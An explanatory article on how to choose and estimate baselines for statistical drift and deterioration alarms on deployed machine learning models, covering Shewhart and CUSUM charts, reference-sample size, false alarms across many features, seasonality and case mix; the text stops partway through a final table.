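# Choosing the baseline for drift and deterioration alarms in AI monitoring

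## What does a monitoring alarm compare the system with?

A monitoring alarm for an AI system is a statistical rule that compares the system's current behaviour with a baseline, the level or distribution treated as normal, and sounds when the difference is too large to attribute to chance. Organisations use these alarms because a machine learning model can get worse after it is installed, even if its code does not change. The patients, payments or documents it handles change, and the patterns it learned in training stop holding. Most baselines come from data gathered during an earlier reference period. The alarm tests new observations against the baseline during the monitoring period that follows.

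The technique comes from factories. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart* (Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay, 2024) traces control charts to Walter Shewhart's work in the 1920s, and the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart to Page in 1954. Hospitals later adopted the same charts to monitor quality of care, and *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) proposes that hospitals also use them to monitor their prediction algorithms.

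### Drift and deterioration

Drift is any change over time in a system's inputs, its outputs or the relation between them, whether or not it does harm. Deterioration is a decline in how well the system does its task. People often confuse the two, which causes a lot of needless alarm.

Input drift is a change in the distribution of X, caused for example by older patients, larger orders or a new scanner. It can be harmless. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports that Eck and colleagues checked deployed supply-chain models with Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests, which measure how far apart two distributions are. Every test was highly significant, but none of the shifts mattered in practice. With enough data, a significance test will detect differences far too small to have a practical effect.

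The relation between X and Y can change too, and the usual name for this is concept drift. Feng and colleagues give the example of a system that forecasts low blood pressure from a patient's vital signs and medication history. If the hospital adopts new guidelines for treating low blood pressure, the same medication history no longer predicts the same blood pressure. The patients may look exactly as before. (Researchers also separate out a shift in how common Y is, for instance when fraud becomes more frequent.)

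As an example of deterioration, Feng and colleagues cite an algorithm that identified emergency patients at high risk of admission. Its performance dropped when COVID-19 arrived. It relied on inputs such as respiratory rate and how the patient had reached the hospital, and the epidemic changed both. Drift and deterioration occurred together in this case, but no one could have known from the inputs alone that performance would drop.

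An alarm on the inputs needs only the inputs, while an alarm on the error rate also needs labels, the true outcomes against which predictions are scored. Input alarms can miss harmful changes, however, because concept drift can change the relation between inputs and outcomes without changing the distribution of the inputs. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, injected artificial drift into a fraud dataset of about 590,000 transactions and withheld the labels for simulated periods of 30 to 180 days. A combination of label-free indicators detected every case in which the inputs changed, but missed the drift when only the relation between inputs and fraud changed. The perfect detection rate deserves some caution, since the drift was artificial and Solozobov chose its size. The missed drift is a firmer result, because no test on the inputs alone can detect a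 change that leaves their distribution the same. Such changes are realistic, since fraudsters have an incentive to make fraudulent payments look legitimate.

An error-rate alarm does not identify the cause of the errors. Accuracy can fall because the patients are different or because the disease has changed, so Feng and colleagues recommend separate charts for the inputs and for the relation between inputs and outcomes, to show the hospital where to start looking. The error rate is still the most direct measure of whether the system has become worse at its job.

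### Why labels arrive late

The true outcome is often not available when the system makes its prediction. A bank learns that a card payment was fraudulent when the customer complains, days or weeks later according to Solozobov; *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* gives 30 to 180 days for fraud. Insurance claims can take months or years to resolve. A prediction of 30-day survival cannot be labelled until the 30 days have passed, unless the patient dies sooner.

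One way to avoid the wait is to score the system on an earlier outcome. Feng and colleagues suggest checking how well a 30-day survival model predicts survival to day five. They argue that the substitute need not meet the standard for surrogate outcomes in drug trials, because a false alarm here is much less serious than a wrong conclusion about a drug.

Labels can also mislead when they do arrive. Suppose the blood pressure system warns that a patient will have a dangerous drop within half an hour, the staff give fluids, and no drop follows. The warning may have been wrong or the treatment may have worked, but naive scoring counts an error either way. Feng and colleagues conclude that a more effective system will therefore appear to degrade faster. Withholding the predictions for a random group of patients would give an unbiased error rate but raises an obvious ethical problem, and Feng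 and colleagues see no definitive solution.

### From the reference period to a control limit

Statistical textbooks call the reference period Phase I and the monitoring period Phase II. *Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I*, a chapter of an online textbook, introduces the idea with a science project by eleven-year-old Patrick Nolan, who recorded when his school bus arrived for about five weeks. The average was 18.9 minutes past eight. On two mornings the bus came later than 27.4 minutes past eight, which was three standard deviations above the average. Patrick explained in his notes that the door opener had broken on one of those mornings and a new driver had the route on the other.

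The line at 27.4 minutes is a control limit, the value beyond which the alarm sounds. It is meant to catch problems that somebody can fix, without setting off the alarm for ordinary variation. Traffic and slow boarding make the bus a little early or late every day, and nobody can do much about them. Statisticians call this common-cause variation. A broken door is a special cause, which somebody can find and fix.

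In Phase I, the analyst reviews the reference period, investigates the points outside the limits, removes those whose cause will not recur, and recalculates the limits. Monitoring begins only after this, because unusual days left in the reference data widen the limits and can hide later trouble of the same size.

### The Shewhart chart

A Shewhart chart judges each new observation on its own. For a proportion such as an error rate, the upper control limit is

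upper limit = p₀ + 3 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where p₀ is the baseline error rate and n is the number of cases in each check. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the rate in a sample of n cases and the true rate. A monitor who cares only about deterioration can ignore the lower limit, since a low error rate is good news (or a labelling fault).

Suppose a classifier has a true error rate of 10%, and each week staff label 500 of its cases and count the mistakes. The standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9/500), or 1.34 percentage points. The upper limit is three standard errors above 10%, or about 14.0%, so the alarm sounds in any week with 71 or more errors.

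Now and then 71 errors will turn up by bad luck. That is a false alarm: the chart has sounded and the classifier is as good as ever. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a handbook of these methods, and NIST's *What are Control Charts?* gives the chance of a normally distributed value landing more than three standard deviations out on one side as 0.00135. If each week carries that chance independently, the mean wait for a false alarm is 1/0.00135, or about 740 weeks. This is the chart's average run length, the mean number of observations until the alarm sounds. (The normal curve is an approximation. Error counts have a slightly longer upper tail, and the exact binomial calculation gives a false alarm about once in 560 weeks. For comparing rules the round 740 will do.)

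The fourteen years between false alarms is an average, and the waits vary a great deal, so a chart has about a 7% chance of a false alarm within its first year. A company that ran 100 such charts on unrelated measures would get one every seven or eight weeks on average.

Now suppose the true error rate rises to 13% and stays there. The limit is still 14.0%, only 0.68 standard errors above the true rate, so the observed error rate has roughly a 25% chance of crossing it each week. The average run length drops to about 4 weeks. This is the average detection delay, the time from the start of a decline to the alarm. The delay also varies widely, and in about one case in 17 the chart has still not raised an alarm after ten weeks.

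Late labels add to this delay. If staff can label a case only 180 days after the prediction, the four weeks become about thirty, and the classifier keeps making its extra mistakes throughout that time.

Moving the limit trades one kind of error for the other. At two standard errors instead of three, the limit falls to 12.7% and the rise to 13% sets off the alarm in under two weeks on average, but a false alarm occurs about every 44 weeks. NIST calls the customary risk of about two in a thousand "a purely arbitrary number" and says the choice depends on how much risk the managers will take. A hospital that must pull a clinician off the ward for each investigation might well choose differently from a shop whose engineers can check a dashboard.

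### The CUSUM

The Shewhart chart forgets. Six weeks in a row at 12% would worry any sensible person, but each of them sits below 14.0% and the chart stays silent. A CUSUM adds up the excess instead:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − p₀ − k)

Here xₜ is this week's error rate, p₀ is again the baseline, and k is an allowance for harmless variation. The sum S starts at zero and never drops below it, so a long run of good weeks cannot offset a later decline. The alarm sounds when S passes a limit h.

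*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, another chapter of the same textbook, repeats the usual advice to set k to half the shift that one wants to catch quickly. For the weekly classifier, a monitor who wants to catch a rise from 10% to 11% would set k at 0.5 points. Each week at exactly 12% then adds 1.5 points to the sum. The sum is 7.5 after five weeks and 9.0 after six, so with h at 8.1 points the alarm sounds in the sixth week.

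The figure of 8.1 comes from matching the false alarm rate of the Shewhart chart, so that the comparison is fair. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay use an approximation by Siegmund for the average run length of a one-sided CUSUM:

average run length ≈ (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

All quantities are in standard errors. Δ is the true shift minus k, and b is h plus 1.166. With no shift, Δ is −0.37 and b is 7.20, which gives about 750 weeks between false alarms. Putting in larger shifts, and doing the normal calculation for the Shewhart chart, gives these mean waits:

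| True error rate | Shewhart chart, limit 14.0% | CUSUM, k = 0.5 and h = 8.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | 740 weeks | 750 weeks |
| 11% | 65 weeks | 16 weeks |
| 12% | 12 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 13% | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 15% | 1.4 weeks | 2 weeks |

The CUSUM detects a small, lasting decline far faster than the Shewhart chart. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster for a sudden large decline, since a single terrible week is enough to cross its limit. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* reports the same pattern for charts that monitor shifts in both directions. After a shift of one standard deviation, the Shewhart chart takes 44 observations on average to raise an alarm and the CUSUM takes about 10. After a shift of three standard deviations, the Shewhart chart takes 2.0 and the CUSUM 2.6. Many practitioners therefore run both.

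The arithmetic works for AI systems with little change, because both rules need only a stream of numbers. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) describes a CUSUM that checks whether an image classifier's stated probabilities match what happens, without access to the network's inner workings. Feng and colleagues simulated the blood pressure system with one new patient at each step. At patient 30, they slightly changed the patients' average starting pressure and made a larger change to the relation between inputs and outcome. The CUSUM crossed its limit at patient 35. This single simulated run illustrates the method but does not show how fast such alarms work on a real ward.

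In both rules, the baseline p₀ affects more than the centre of the chart. The Shewhart formula uses it as the centre and in the standard error, so a higher baseline raises the limit and increases its distance from the centre. The CUSUM subtracts p₀ from every observation, so any error in p₀ accumulates each week. The figures above also assume that the true baseline of 10% is known. In practice, p₀ is an estimate from the reference period, and *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) notes that some charts built on such estimates give alarms too often and others too rarely.

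### Where a baseline can come from

The weekly classifier takes its baseline from its own past, which is the usual choice. That baseline might be an average over the reference period or the best result on record. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes a detector that stores the highest performance level it has measured so far and signals drift when the current level falls below a set fraction of it. The baseline may also stay fixed, or the monitor may recompute it from recent weeks.

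Comparing a system with its own past doesn't show whether its quality is acceptable. *Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I* gives the example of a factory that made cardboard cans for frozen orange juice. Inspectors took 30 samples of 50 cans each. After removing two bad samples whose causes they had found, the analysts judged the process stable, with an average defect rate of 21.5% and control limits at 4.1% and 38.9%. The managers found that defect rate unacceptable, but a chart with those limits would have raised no alarm as long as the factory kept spoiling about a fifth of its cans.

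The managers could have answered their question with an outside standard, such as a contract, a regulation or a maker's specification. Feng and colleagues imagine a specification for the blood pressure system that requires predictions to be within 5 mmHg of the measured value 95% of the time. If a contract allowed 8% errors, the weekly classifier at 10% would be in breach from the first week, however steady its chart. According to the textbook, specification limits must be kept off control charts because readers confuse them with the limits computed from data, which describe how the process behaves rather than how somebody wants it to behave.

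An alarm can also compare the system with another system. Solozobov notes that large payment processors run a candidate model alongside the current one before they promote it. Both models get the same cases, so a week of hard cases raises both error rates, and the gap between them stays informative. But if a new kind of fraud raises both error rates equally, the gap doesn't change, and an alarm based on it will miss the problem.

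The last anchor is a calendar date. A law or company policy can set a day or year and treat whatever risk or ability existed then as normal. This is easy to write down and works even where nobody has collected a series of measurements. It also makes the level of risk on that date acceptable, even if nobody would have accepted it on other grounds.

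## How much reference data does an alarm need?

The weekly classifier's control limit of 14.0% assumed a known error rate of 10%, but in practice the baseline has to be estimated from labelled cases. Even if the reference period is sound, two teams that label different cases for the same classifier will get different estimates and therefore set different control limits.

Suppose a hundred teams run identical copies of the classifier, and each estimates its baseline from four weeks of labels, or 2,000 cases. The standard error of each estimate is √(0.1 × 0.9/2,000), or 0.67 percentage points. About ten teams will get an estimate above 10.9%, and about ten will get one below 9.1%.

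A team that estimates its baseline error rate at 10.9% sets its control limit at 15.0%. When the true error rate rises to 13%, its alarm takes about 11 weeks on average to go off, compared with 4 for a team with the correct baseline. A team that estimates its baseline at 9.1% sets its limit at 13.0% and catches the same rise in 2 weeks, but it gets a false alarm about every 80 weeks instead of every 740. The team with the low baseline will learn that something is wrong when it investigates alarms and finds nothing, while the team with the high baseline sees few alarms and has no reason to suspect a problem.

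More data narrows the spread, but slowly, because halving the error of an estimate takes four times as large a sample. The table uses the same normal approximation as before. Its ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the teams, so one team in five falls outside them.

| Reference period | Estimated baseline | Weeks between false alarms | Weeks to detect a rise to 13% |
|---|---|---|---|
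| 4 weeks (2,000 cases) | 9.1% to 10.9% | 80 to 11,400 | 2 to 11 |
| 12 weeks (6,000 cases) | 9.5% to 10.5% | 190 to 3,400 | 3 to 7 |
| 52 weeks (26,000 cases) | 9.8% to 10.2% | 380 to 1,500 | 3 to 5 |
| True rate known | 10% | 740 | 4 |

Even with 26,000 labelled cases and an estimate within a quarter of a point of the truth, the false alarm rate still varies by a factor of four. This is because the limit lies far out in the tail of the distribution, where a small shift in the limit greatly changes the chance of crossing it.

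Statisticians have long known that estimating a control chart's parameters from data affects how the chart performs. Jensen, Jones-Farmer and colleagues (2006) reviewed the literature on this in *Effects of Parameter Estimation on Control Chart Properties* and noted that many evaluations of control charts still assume the analyst knows the true parameter values.

### The same problem in a CUSUM

*Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (Gandy and Kvaløy, 2011) illustrates the effect on a CUSUM with a simple case. The observations are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. The chart looks for an upward shift of 1, so the allowance k is 0.5, and the alarm sounds when the sum reaches 2.84. If the analyst knows the true mean, the average run length without any shift is 100 observations. The paper then replaces the true mean with the average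 of n past observations and examines how the run length varies from one reference sample to the next.

They show the results as box plots. Siegmund's approximation, which gave the CUSUM figures for the weekly classifier, puts rough numbers on them:

| Reference observations | Run length, middle 80% of charts | Run length, middle 95% of charts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46 to 246 | 32 to 413 |
| 100 | 57 to 187 | 43 to 266 |
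| 500 | 77 to 131 | 67 to 152 |
| 1,000 | 83 to 121 | 75 to 134 |

With 50 reference observations, one chart in ten gives false alarms more than twice as often as its designer intended. Gandy and Kvaløy describe the effect as substantial even at 1,000 observations, and the table supports this, since one chart in twenty is still outside the range from 75 to 134. In practice, though, a hospital that planned for a false alarm every 100 days could probably tolerate one every 83.

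### Raising the limit to allow for a bad estimate

An analyst cannot tell from the reference data whether the baseline came out too high or too low, but can work out how large the error is likely to be and raise the limit to cover it. Gandy and Kvaløy do this with the bootstrap, a method that draws artificial samples from the data in hand to see how much an estimate would vary. For a chart that should run for 100 observations between false alarms, the procedure goes like this:

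1. Estimate the mean and standard deviation from the reference observations, and compute the limit that would give a run length of 100 if these estimates were exact. Call it the naive limit.
2. Pretend that the estimated distribution is the truth. Draw many artificial reference samples from it, each as large as the real one. (Gandy and Kvaløy draw 1,000.)
3. For each artificial sample, estimate the mean and standard deviation again and find two limits. One is the naive limit that somebody holding only this sample would choose. The other is the limit that this person would actually need, given that the observations come from the distribution in step 2. The difference is the shortfall.
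4. Find the shortfall that only 10% of the artificial samples exceed, and add it to the naive limit from step 1.

About 90% of the charts that analysts build this way should have a run length of at least 100. Gandy and Kvaløy recommend working with the logarithms of the limits, which makes the guarantee more accurate in small samples. The logarithmic version achieved 89.6% in their simulations with 50 reference observations and a 90% target.

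The artificial samples can come from a fitted normal curve or from the reference observations themselves, drawn with replacement. The fitted curve is risky if the data are not normal. When Gandy and Kvaløy tested the chart on strongly skewed data, the version based on a normal curve did not meet its guarantee, while resampling the observations worked well, especially with 500 observations. But for Shewhart charts with small reference samples they prefer a fitted curve, because these charts depend on the extreme tail and a small sample contains few extreme values to resample.

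The adjustment slows detection. Gandy and Kvaløy compared charts with and without it, using 50 and 500 reference observations, and found that the delay increased only slightly. We can calculate the increase in the simple case above, where the standard deviation is known. With 500 reference observations, the adjustment raises the limit from 2.84 to about 3.11 and the mean delay after a shift of 1 from 6.0 observations to 6.6. With 50, it raises the limit to 3.85 and the delay to about 8, which is a third longer than without the adjustment and perhaps more than a slight increase.

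These delays apply when the chart's baseline happens to be right. The guarantee covers only false alarms, and the adjustment further delays detection when the baseline is too high. With 50 reference observations and a baseline at the 90th percentile, the adjustment raises the delay from 8 observations to 11. A team that worries more about missed declines than false alarms may reasonably leave the limit unadjusted.

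For the weekly classifier, adjusting the limit to allow for a very short reference period can greatly slow detection. To give 90% of the teams at least 740 weeks between false alarms, a four-week baseline needs a limit of about 3.8 standard errors instead of 3. A team with a correct baseline would then take 12 weeks to detect a rise to 13%, three times as long as with a limit of 3. With a year of reference data, the same guarantee needs a limit of 3.2 standard errors, and detection takes about 5 weeks. The adjustment is therefore a good way to handle a moderately uncertain baseline, but it doesn't remove the need to collect enough reference data.

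### Should one judge an alarm by its own baseline or by the average?

The run lengths in the CUSUM table are conditional, meaning that each is the average run length of a chart with one particular baseline. Averaging over all the baselines that the reference period might have produced gives the unconditional run length. Statisticians disagree about which one a user should care about.

Gandy and Kvaløy argue for the conditional figure because organisations usually estimate the baseline once and keep it for some time, even after an alarm, and sometimes run several charts on the same estimates. *Sensor Monitoring Towards Industry 4.0* (2026) proves that, for a chart that tracks several variables at once, the chance of a false alarm depends on the reference sample and is the same at every check once that sample is fixed. A team whose baseline happens to give a high false alarm rate therefore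 keeps that rate until somebody re-estimates the baseline.

The average run length can also mislead. In the CUSUM example with 50 reference observations, the average over all baselines is about 130, although half of the charts have run lengths below 100. A minority of charts with high baselines have run lengths of several hundred, which raises the average. Lowering the limit would bring the average back to 100, but Gandy and Kvaløy point out that this correction goes in the wrong direction, because it would give more false alarms to the teams that already have too many.

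The same oddity is more extreme for the weekly classifier. With four-week baselines, the mean run length across teams is more than 10,000 weeks on the normal approximation, compared with 740 for a known baseline. Yet the chance that a randomly chosen team gets a false alarm in its first year rises from about 7% to about 16%.

Lombard and Hawkins (2019), in *CUSUM Average Run Length*, defend the unconditional figure, at least for self-starting charts, which keep updating their estimates as observations arrive. Keefe, Woodall and Jones-Farmer had argued in 2015 that users of such charts would experience different run lengths because their earliest readings differed. Lombard and Hawkins reply that the method requires the user to collect fresh readings each time the chart restarts after an alarm, so the user sees only one run from any given starting sample. Over many restarts, the run lengths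 average out to the nominal value even though the starting samples differ. They describe the conditional run length as "a notional rather than a real construct".

They also compare this with the t-test, the standard test for a difference between two means. If you hold one sample's mean fixed at its observed value, the test's error rate is no longer the nominal 5% and would vary from one researcher to the next. Nobody considers this a defect, because each new test uses new samples.

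Both sides are right about the procedure they have in mind, so the answer depends on what a team does after an alarm. If the team returns to the same stored baseline, the conditional run length applies. If it collects a new baseline each time, the unconditional run length applies, provided there are enough restarts for an average to be meaningful. A chart with a nominal run length of 740 weeks will rarely meet that condition, since hardly any classifier will stay in use long enough for a second false alarm. For a single deployed system with a stored baseline, the conditional figure is the better guide. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* recommends that analysts report which kind of guarantee they are giving and store the reference sample size with the limits, so that later users don't mistake an estimate for a known constant.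 Both steps are worth taking because they take almost no effort.

### How many observations are enough?

Published recommendations range from about a hundred observations to several thousand. Lombard and Hawkins say that an ordinary CUSUM needs many hundreds of reference readings before it behaves as though the true values were known. *Estimated Phase II Weibull control chart for monitoring times between events* (2025) simulated a chart for the times between events such as failures, with reference samples from 30 to 8,000. The average run length came close to the nominal 370 only with more than 5,000 reference observations.

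Tran (2026), in *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization*, recommends far less reference data, at least 100 groups. Tran simulated short factory runs of 30 inspections and designed the chart to last the whole run, on average, without a false alarm. With 25 reference groups of five items each, the mean run length was 29.2 inspections, and one chart in twenty fell below 25. With 100 groups, the mean was 29.7, and one chart in twenty fell below about 27.6. But the count stops when the production run ends, so no run length can exceed 31, which rules out the very long run lengths that stretch the other results. An AI system that runs for years has no such limit, and 100 groups would be an optimistic target for it.

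It helps to measure the reference data as a multiple of the data in a single check. A baseline from four weeks of data has half the standard error of one weekly check, whether the team labels 500 cases a week or 5,000. Labelling more cases every week makes the chart more sensitive but does not change the baseline's uncertainty relative to each check.

Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, works this out for a common alarm on the inputs, the Population Stability Index (PSI). The PSI divides the data into categories and compares the share pⱼ of the reference data in each category with the share qⱼ of the new data:

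PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(pⱼ/qⱼ)

The population stability index (PSI) is zero when each category has the same share of cases in the reference data and the new data, and chance differences push it above zero even without drift. In industry, a value below 0.10 counts as a small change and one of 0.25 or more as a reason to act. Ba objects that the false alarm rate depends on the number of categories and the sample sizes, which these cut-offs ignore. A proper test multiplies the PSI by a factor and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution. The factor is m, the number of new cases, if the reference distribution is exact, and the smaller nm/(n + m) if it is estimated from n cases.

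An analyst who uses the first factor where the second belongs treats the estimate as exact. Ba finds that, with five categories and equal sample sizes, this mistake raises the false alarm rate from the intended 5% to about 31.5%. The same formulas give about 11% when the reference sample is four times as large as the new one, 7% when it is ten times as large, and 5.2% when it is a hundred times as large.

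Ba's rates suggest that ten or twenty reference checks are nearly sufficient, but only on average over all possible reference samples and at a 5% level, where the limit is not very far out in the tail. With a year of reference data, the weekly classifier's false alarm rate is also only about 14% above the intended one on average, though individual teams range from a false alarm every 380 weeks to one every 1,500. A company that only wants to plan for the total number of investigations across many systems can stop at a few dozen checks, but a hospital that depends on one chart should collect more or raise its limit.

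All these figures assume independent observations. If the 2,000 cases come from 200 patients with ten visits each, the baseline contains less information than 2,000 independent cases would, and the spread is wider.

### Many features, tested every day

The calculations so far concern one chart. Monitoring software often tests every input feature separately, every day, and each test can raise a false alarm. For a model with 14 features and independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. In a month with no drift, the staff would receive about 21 alarms.

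In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, Singh (2026) counted false alarms in an experiment using about 30,000 records with 14 features from Adult Income, a standard test dataset. Singh kept the reference dataset fixed and drew a batch from that same data on each of 30 simulated days, so every alarm was false. Singh ran the simulation five times for each batch size.

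The PSI, with ten bins and an alarm at 0.2, did very badly on small batches. With 50 cases a day it sounded on all 30 days, and with 100 a day on 29. The count fell to about 12 days at 150 cases, 1.6 at 200 and none at 300. Ba's formula explains the result at 50 cases. With ten bins, chance alone gives an average PSI of about 9/50, or 0.18, so each of the 14 features is close to the alarm level every day. But at 100 cases, the formula predicts far fewer alarms than Singh found. Empty bins may be responsible, because the PSI contains a logarithm that is undefined when a bin has no cases, and software has to work around this. Even a huge reference dataset doesn't help if each day's batch is tiny.

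Singh also tested three methods that calculate a significance level: the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, MMD and LSDD. On average, these gave false alarms on less than one day in 30. That is suspiciously low, because even one test a day at the 5% level should give 1.5 false alarms in 30 days. A low count also doesn't show that a method can detect real changes. MMD rarely gave a false alarm, but it also failed to detect the change when Singh shifted the ages in the data by up to 20 years. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test sounded on 90% of days after a 20-year shift but on only 30% after a 5-year shift.

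The usual way to limit false alarms from running many tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Singh concludes that it reduces false alarms substantially, but the detailed counts are identical with and without it at every batch size. Singh also gives the corrected level as 0.007, when 0.05/14 is about 0.0036. The experiment provides good evidence about the PSI on small batches but little evidence about the Bonferroni correction.

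In theory, the Bonferroni correction, which tests each of the 14 features at 0.0036, lowers the chance of a false alarm to about 5% a day. That still leaves one or two false alarms a month, because the correction accounts for the number of features but not the number of days. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) warns that a stricter level also hides real changes, and suggests controlling the false discovery rate instead, which is roughly the share of all alarms that are false. Ba recommends the standard procedure for this, by Benjamini and Hochberg. It sorts the features by p-value from lowest to highest, finds the last one whose p-value is at most 0.05 times its rank divided by 14, and flags that feature and all those before it. When several features have drifted, this catches more of them than Bonferroni. When none has drifted and the tests are independent, it raises a false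 alarm on about 5% of days, as Bonferroni does.

An accurate baseline also matters more when the limits are wider. With a 9.1% baseline, the weekly classifier gives false alarms about nine times as often as intended at three standard errors, and about 22 times as often at four. A team that widens its limits because it has many charts therefore needs more reference data for each chart.

*Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) describes how frequent, low-quality alerts lead to alert fatigue, after which clinicians override most alerts. It cites override rates of 49% to 96% for drug safety alerts and false alert rates of 86% to 99% for clinical monitoring systems.

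A company with many small baselines can get into that range without any fault in its software. A hundred weekly charts with known baselines would give about seven false alarms a year, or about 25 if each chart had its own four-week baseline. Suppose two of the hundred systems deteriorate that year and the charts catch both. Two of nine alarms would then be real with known baselines, compared with two of 27 with four-week baselines. Staff who had investigated a dozen alarms and found nothing might well ignore the next one.

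## Which data should serve as the reference?

A large reference sample gives a precise baseline, but it may still describe the wrong conditions. A team that deploys a classifier can usually choose its reference from the training data, the test data held back from training, the first weeks of live use, or a longer period of live use chosen later. Each of these differs from ordinary use in some way.

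### Training data and test data

Training data are the worst choice for an error-rate alarm. A model partly memorises the cases it learned from, so it makes fewer errors on them than on new cases (overfitting). Suppose the weekly classifier gets 4% of its training cases wrong and 10% of new ones. A baseline of 4% puts the control limit at 6.6%, so the alarm sounds almost every week from deployment.

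NannyML's blog post *Why Relying on Training Data for ML Monitoring Can Trick You* illustrates this with a classifier trained on Californian housing data. With the training data as the reference, estimated performance dropped sharply as soon as the simulated live period began, and the number of alerts jumped. Using the test data instead avoided the drop and produced fewer alerts. NannyML sells monitoring software and gives no counts, but the result is consistent with overfitting. The objection to training data is weaker for an alarm that monitors only the inputs, because overfitting affects the model's errors and not the ages or incomes in the data.

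Test data avoid overfitting but usually come from the same collection as the training data. Developers often clean that collection by dropping incomplete records and unreadable images, which keep arriving in live use. If incomplete records make up 10% of live cases and the classifier gets 30% of them wrong, its live error rate is 12% even though its test error rate was 10%. The alarm would take about 12 weeks to sound, and staff would then look for a recent change even though the error rate had been 12% from the start.

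### The first weeks, or a later period?

Live data include incomplete records, but the first weeks of live use may not be typical. A hospital might start with one enthusiastic ward, and people change how they use a tool as they get to know it.

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, observed such a change at one of two NHS trusts, which are organisations that run public hospitals in the UK. They were testing a monitoring platform on two commercial AI tools that read chest X-rays. At each trust, four clinicians reviewed 180 X-rays each over ten sessions in three months, and accepted or rejected the AI's findings. At one trust, the acceptance rate showed no trend. At the other, it started at about 70%, and the fitted model implies that it reached about 82% by the last session. Without true diagnoses, nobody can tell whether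 these clinicians became complacent or learned that the tool was reliable. Either way, a baseline from the first sessions would have been out of date within three months. (With only four clinicians at the trust, the trend itself is uncertain.)

A later period avoids the novelty. NannyML advises picking one in which the model performs well, but this is risky if the team just picks the best results. Suppose the weekly classifier's true error rate stays at 10% all year and the team uses the best of 13 four-week blocks as its reference. That block's error rate will average about 8.9% by luck alone. Using it as the baseline gives a false alarm about every 45 weeks instead of every 740. It is safer to choose the period by its dates and by what was happening at the time, before looking at the error rates.

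### What can go wrong with a one-month reference?

*Agent or Human?* (October 2026) shows how much a model's performance can vary between months even if nobody changes the model. To build detectors of AI-written code, Horikawa, Li and colleagues collected 7.8 million commits (recorded changes to a program) from 1,226 public projects and removed the signatures that AI coding tools leave. They trained one detector on commits from June 2025, froze it, and tested it on each of the next 14 months.

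AUC measures the detector's performance as the chance that it scores a randomly chosen AI commit higher than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5. For commits by GitHub's Copilot agent, the AUC fell from 0.83 in July 2025 to 0.61 in May 2026, then recovered to 0.78 in August without retraining. Detectors trained on more recent commits dipped in the same months, so the age of the training data doesn't explain the fall.

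Horikawa and colleagues suggest that a change in how people merged Copilot's work caused the dip. The share of Copilot's commit messages with a line reading "Initial plan" fell from 26.3% in February to 8.8% in April and later recovered. They did not test this explanation, and the example is limited to one dip in one tool.

A team that used July 2025 as its reference would consider the recovered detector slightly degraded, while a team that used May 2026 would consider an AUC of 0.61 normal. Neither team could have found its mistake in the reference data. With one month of commits, a team can calculate the sampling error within that month but not how much performance varies between months, so a limit based only on sampling error may be far too tight. Measuring that variation requires reference data from several separate months.

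A longer reference period can also mix conditions that should be kept separate. The monitor in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) estimated its reference accuracy from a window of 1,000 cases. The estimate was off by 0.003 on data with one abrupt change, but by 0.313 on data in which earlier conditions kept returning. The larger error arose because the window included cases from several of those conditions.

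### Matching the season

If conditions return every year, the team may need to compare each period with the same season a year earlier. In *Open-Source Drift Detection Tools in Action* (2024), for example, both batches that one tool flagged as drift fell in winter, when the data varied most.

Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Seasonal false alarms in customer churn and decline early-warning systems*, measured the effect of matching seasons. Their company's system warned account managers about customers in decline. It learned from a rule that counted a customer as declining if their spending over six months fell by half or more from the previous six months. A customer with a busy summer therefore appeared to decline every autumn. Islam and Mohammed changed the rule to compare spending with the same six months of the previous year.

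A simulation of 2,000 customers compared the old rule with the season-matched rule. The old rule reported a decline in 27.3% of checks on customers who had no real decline but whose best month was nine times their worst. The season-matched rule did so in at most 0.03%. When some of the simulated series were given a permanent 60% decline, the season-matched rule caught 90.5% of these declines. The old rule caught 82%, missing more because a busy season could hide a real decline. At the company, retraining a model on the season-matched rule reduced the list of shrinking accounts from 119 to 79.

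The season-matched rule needs 18 months of history instead of 12, and it doesn't flag a customer who declined last year and stayed at the lower level. Last year's season may also no longer be a good guide. *CESNET-TimeSeries26* (2026) compared two years of network traffic from 3,541 sources and found that 64% to 83% had changed significantly, depending on the measure. With so much data, many of these changes could be trivial, but the average number of daily connections also fell by about a quarter. The Christmas and summer patterns did repeat, so matching seasons removes the calendar effects but leaves the trend.

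A team with several years of data can model seasonal variation instead. Feng and colleagues recommend predicting each observation from the known sources of variation, then running the control chart on the residuals, which are the differences between the observed and predicted values.

### When the mix of cases changes

Error rates also depend on the case mix, meaning the shares of different kinds of cases. Suppose the weekly classifier gets 7.5% of routine cases wrong and 20% of difficult ones. In the reference period, a week's 500 cases include 100 difficult ones, which gives an overall error rate of 10%. The table shows what can happen later:

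| | Routine cases | Difficult cases | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference period | 30 errors in 400 (7.5%) | 20 errors in 100 (20%) | 10.0% |
| More difficult cases | 21 errors in 280 (7.5%) | 44 errors in 220 (20%) | 13.0% |
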